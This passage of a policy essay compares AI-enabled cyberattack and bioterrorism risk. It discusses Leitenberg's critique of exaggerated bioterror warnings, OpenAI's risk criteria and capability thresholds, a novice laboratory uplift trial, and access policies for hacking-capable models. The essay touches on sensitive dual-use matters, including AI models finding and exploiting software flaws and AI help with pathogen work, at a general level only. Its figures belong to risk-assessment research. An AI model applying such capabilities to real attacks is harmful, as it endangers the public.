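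Some researchers try to work around this by assuming that small and large attacks follow a single pattern, called a power law. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use an estimate for chemical and biological terrorism in which an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. Each tenfold step up in size then adds about three times as many expected deaths as the step below it (10 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 3). Nearly all the expected deaths therefore come from the largest attacks, none of which has happened.

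They extend that pattern to attacks that kill more than five billion people and estimate that bioterrorism has about a 1.4 in a million chance of causing human extinction each year, which they call a rough guess. The extrapolation is weak, partly because the pattern seems to mix injuries with deaths. Their example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties is Aum Shinrikyo's, which injured thousands but killed 13. The extrapolation also extends from that attack to one millions of times larger.

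They have a better reason for concern, which does not depend on the power law. With a contagious pathogen, a small attack can cause great harm. One infected traveller might start an epidemic that kills millions, while a hacker who wants to black out a hundred utilities usually has to break into each one. NotPetya partly escaped this limit by copying itself.

### Leitenberg's case that officials exaggerated bioterrorism

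Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, made much the same charge about bioterrorism that critics made about a cyber Pearl Harbor, writing that officials had "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" the risk. In January 2005 Bill Frist, the majority leader of the US Senate, had called a bioterrorist attack inevitable within ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after the Tokyo subway attack, prominent figures also predicted a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years. Terrorists have not carried out a biological attack on that scale.

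Leitenberg also examined the exercises that officials used to make the danger vivid. In Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, the organisers assumed that each patient would infect ten others, although the historical average was three. At three, one case leads to 243 new cases in the fifth round of infection (3⁵). At ten, it leads to 100,000, so the players had almost no chance of containing the outbreak. The scenarios also started with terrorists who already had a working weapon, and left out how they had made it. OpenAI's account of a cyber catastrophe instead leaves out the steps between the break-in and the disaster.

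Leitenberg's argument about neglected dangers is better supported than Chatham House's similar argument about cyber warnings, because he gives budgets. The US National Institutes of Health planned to spend $1.76 billion on biodefence research in 2006 and $120 million on influenza, although ordinary flu had killed an average of 36,000 Americans a year. In the newspaper article *Bioterrorism, hyped*, Leitenberg (2006) put total spending against bioterrorism since 2002 at $33 billion or more and warned that a flu pandemic was the more likely disaster.

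He also claimed, more speculatively, that the warnings had encouraged terrorists. He believed American officials had aroused al-Qaida's interest in biological weapons by talking about how easy they were. That may be true, but one group's example is weak evidence that such warnings generally encourage terrorists.

Leitenberg declined to compare bioterrorism with cyberterrorism, but he mentioned, as a contrast, that attackers had targeted American military computers up to 250,000 times in 1995 and that government auditors had called 65% of the attacks successful. He accepted these figures without asking how serious the attacks were. Brito and Watkins later raised that question about similar counts.

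Millett and Snyder-Beattie answer this kind of scepticism by pointing to the severity of pandemics. The 1918 influenza killed more than 50 million people, and smallpox killed perhaps ten times as many in the twentieth century. They argue that evolution often limits how deadly a contagious disease becomes, but that laboratories might one day combine the worst features of several diseases. A few groups, including Aum Shinrikyo, have wanted to cause human extinction but have so far lacked the means.

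Leitenberg started from the same pandemics and concluded that governments should prepare for natural disease. The two views differ more on how likely an attack is than on what to do, because vaccine factories and disease surveillance help against both natural and deliberate outbreaks. COVID-19 was the kind of emergency he had asked governments to prepare for, and the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Scientists still dispute whether it came from animals or a laboratory accident, but nobody has shown that it was an attack.

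Gerald Epstein, a biosecurity specialist, told Congress in 2005 that because defences take years to build, terrorists' present abilities mattered less than the spread of biotechnology, which would eventually put biological weapons within their reach. Leitenberg objected that serious military planners do not credit enemies with abilities they don't have. Developers who set AI thresholds reason like Epstein, preparing for abilities that their next models might provide.

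### Where the two dangers differ

| | Cyberattack | Bioterrorism |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on record | About 7,100 extortion cases in 2025 alone | 33 in fifty years |
| Known deaths | Dozens, perhaps hundreds, mostly through delayed hospital care | 9 |
| Worst comparable disaster | Hurricane Maria and the long blackout after it, 2,975 deaths | 1918 influenza, over 50 million deaths |
| Spreads by itself | Sometimes, between machines with the same weakness | Yes if the disease is contagious, but anthrax is not |
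| Can victims undo it? | Usually, if they have backups and spare equipment | Survivors may recover, the dead do not |
| Who has done it | Criminals every day, and mostly states for sabotage | A few groups, most of which failed, and some governments in wartime |
| Time to a remedy | Often hours or days | About eleven months from the COVID-19 virus's genome to the first authorised vaccines |

A blackout can affect as many people as a pandemic while doing much less harm. In July 2012 a grid failure in India cut off power to more than 600 million people, and most had it back within a day. The worst natural threat to a grid may be a solar storm like the one in 1859. That storm struck before power grids existed, so past blackouts do not set a firm upper limit on how bad one could be.

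A computer worm has weaknesses that a biological virus lacks. It can infect only machines with the flaw it exploits, and its makers may build in a way to stop it. Marcus Hutchins halted much of WannaCry's spread in 2017 by registering a web address that the worm checked before spreading. Owners can also disconnect a computer for a week far more easily than a government can keep people at home.

Attackers and defenders both learn faster in cybersecurity than in biosecurity. A company that catches an intruder can share the intruder's methods with others the same day. Biodefence teams see few real attacks, though natural outbreaks give them practice. Hackers usually know within seconds whether an exploit has worked, while Aum Shinrikyo could not quickly tell that its anthrax was harmless. Quick feedback probably also helps AI models improve faster at hacking than at laboratory work, since a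 model can try an exploit thousands of times on its own and check each result.

The same AI tool is also more useful to defenders against cyberattacks than to defenders against bioterrorism, because finding a software flaw is the first step in fixing it. Mehraj reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes. Learning how to make a pathogen more dangerous does not provide a treatment. Leitenberg described an American grant for research on countering botulinum toxin in which scientists first planned to make a more stable form of the toxin, which two large weapons programmes had managed only in tiny quantities. AI can help design vaccines and detect outbreaks, but people must still test, manufacture and deliver the vaccines.

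### Applying OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI most closely tracks risks that meet five criteria. The table applies these criteria to a blackout caused by hackers and to the release of a contagious pathogen.

| Criterion | Blackout | Pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: there is a causal path from AI to severe harm | Hackers have cut power, but never widely or for long | Pandemics kill millions, but no terrorist is known to have made a pathogen that could start one |
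| Measurable: tests closely track the potential for that harm | Tests measure break-ins well and lasting blackouts hardly at all | Tests measure knowledge well and laboratory skill poorly |
| Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Only if far larger than any blackout that hackers have caused | Yes, natural pandemics have done far worse |
| Net new: impossible with the tools of 2021 for that attacker, scale or cost | Probably for a small group, less clearly for a major state | Yes for a novice, but not for every state |
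| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can prevent it | People notice at once, but engineers can restore power | The harm builds over weeks, but is hard to stop |

Hackers have shown that they can carry out the first steps of a grid attack but not the last ones. Natural pandemics have killed millions, but terrorists have failed to make and release a pathogen that could do the same. It is hard to say whether hackers or terrorists are further from completing a catastrophic attack.

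The cyber case is clearly weaker on severity. The 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths among New York's eight million people in roughly a day. At that rate, 2,000 deaths would require about 178 million person-days without power, or about 25 million people cut off for a week. That is about a thousand times the disruption of Ukraine's 2015 blackout, even assuming three people per customer. The financial threshold is harder still to reach. GovAI estimates it would take a two-week blackout affecting 100 million people.

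The New York rate is only a rough guide. Deaths might rise sharply after the first few days, as hospital generators run out of fuel, or fall as people reach shelters. Cold weather could make a much smaller blackout just as deadly.

OpenAI's criterion of net novelty supports the cyber case more than it first seems to. Russia could already black out parts of Ukraine with cyberattacks before 2021, but OpenAI also counts a harm as new if it becomes possible for a new kind of attacker or at a much lower cost. An attack that only state hackers had carried out before would therefore count as new if a criminal gang became able to do it. A flood of ordinary extortion, which is closer to what the High threshold describes, is harder to count as new because criminals were already doing it.

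The last criterion favours the cyber case only because OpenAI joined its two parts with "or". People notice a power cut immediately, but the harm becomes severe only if the power stays off for days, while engineers work to restore it. An attack that destroyed large transformers would come closer to causing irreparable harm. A pandemic takes weeks to build, but OpenAI expects "few available societal safeguards" against a new and deadly pathogen.

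### Novices, experts and the biological thresholds

OpenAI's biological thresholds describe the person a model helps. A model reaches High if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021, enough to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous threat, comparable to the agents that American health authorities rank as most dangerous. It also reaches Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

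The cyber thresholds depend on how much of the work a model can automate and how well protected its targets are. Unlike the biological thresholds, they don't mention novices or experts. This difference makes sense because a model can carry out a cyberattack through a computer, while most laboratories still need a person to do the physical work.

The stated harms also differ. OpenAI writes of millions of deaths for the Critical biological threshold. For High, it expects terrorist attacks with known agents to become more likely and more frequent. Past attacks of this kind have killed few people, so the biological High threshold, like the cyber one, relies on future attacks being much worse.

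### What a trial of laboratory novices found

Researchers can test a threshold about novices by giving novices a model and watching what they do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the companies' filters for dangerous biological requests.

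The participants received safety training but no scientific instructions. They tried on their own to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus commonly used in gene therapy. These steps resemble the ones needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three steps (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce this difference. More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI also reached 21 of the 22 monitored stages more often than the other group.

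So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results from all tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, meaning AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. For the three main steps together, the estimate was 1.32 times, with an upper limit of 2.35. Since 6.6% of people succeeded without AI, these figures imply a success rate with AI of about 9%, or at most about 15%.

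Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of novices with AI would finish, compared with 12% of those without it. They greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, and they also overestimated how much AI would help. This is a reason to be cautious about expert forecasts of AI-assisted attacks in general.

The participants also rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. This fits Danzig's view that biology takes practical skill, which a video can convey better than text. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

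The trial understates the danger in some ways, because its models are now more than a year old and attackers might be better trained to use them. It also overstates the danger, because the participants already had a laboratory and an inventory of materials, and did the steps as separate tasks. A terrorist would have to obtain everything secretly and join the steps together. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

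That same summer, OpenAI began treating a model as High in biology. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive proof that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The trial doesn't show that this was a mistake, because a modest laboratory benefit in 2025 could grow quickly as models improve.

AI helped novices far more on a computer than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised the accuracy of people without biology training from about 5% to over 17% on written questions and programming tasks. The sample was small, with ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy and 47 from technical fields. Even so, the contrast suggests that tests on a computer exaggerate how much AI helps people in a laboratory.

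No cyber trial of similar size and design seems to exist. In 2024 Meta asked 62 of its employees, half of them novices, to attack practice systems, first with only the internet and then with its Llama 3 model as well. It found that the model gave no significant benefit to novices or experts. Practice from the first round could have improved the later results, and the model is long out of date.

*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a controlled experiment on defence. Each participant tries to repair two flawed programs by hand and two with AI, with 30 minutes for each. Participants aren't told where the flaws are, so they have to find them first. The experiment can show whether AI helps people patch software, but not whether it helps them carry out attacks.

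A trial measuring how much AI helps novice hackers may matter less now than it would have in 2024. In AISI's tests, models have already completed a simulated break-in without human help, so a novice might contribute little beyond choosing the target. Such a trial would still be useful for industrial sabotage, where the attacker may need to understand the plant.

### Restricting access or giving defenders a head start

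The comparison supports different access policies in the two fields. The argument for restricting access in biology is that few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, while a single misuse could be impossible to contain. The argument for giving cyber defenders early access is that thousands of organisations must find and repair their flaws before attackers have an equally good model. OpenAI's framework reflects this difference. It includes commitments to support pandemic preparedness at the Critical biological threshold and better tools and policies for cyberdefence at the High cyber threshold.

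OpenAI has followed the second policy with its strongest hacking models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's Astra Just Crossed A Line. Now The Rules Get More Complicated* reports that a wider group would get access to Astra for defensive work after the first testers. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of vetted customers. According to Mehraj, OpenAI had used it to help develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The company had sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches.

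The policy also has risks. Anyone who stole those exploits before the maintainers fixed the flaws would have a large supply of zero-days for an operating system that runs much of the internet. A head start helps only if defenders use it, and a volunteer maintainer may need longer to check 304 patches than a model needs to write them.

Restricting biological help also hinders people who develop vaccines, because they need the same knowledge. In 2025 OpenAI therefore announced a programme to give vetted life scientists a less restricted model. If the FBI was right that Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attack, vetting would probably not have prevented it, because he was a trusted scientist with a legitimate reason to work with anthrax. Vetting would be more useful against a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which lacked that kind of access.

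The choice also depends on how quickly people can fix a weakness. Early access helps a browser maker, but a few weeks' notice may do little for a power station that patches only during planned shutdowns. The case for restricting a model's help with attacks on industrial control systems is therefore closer to the case in biology.
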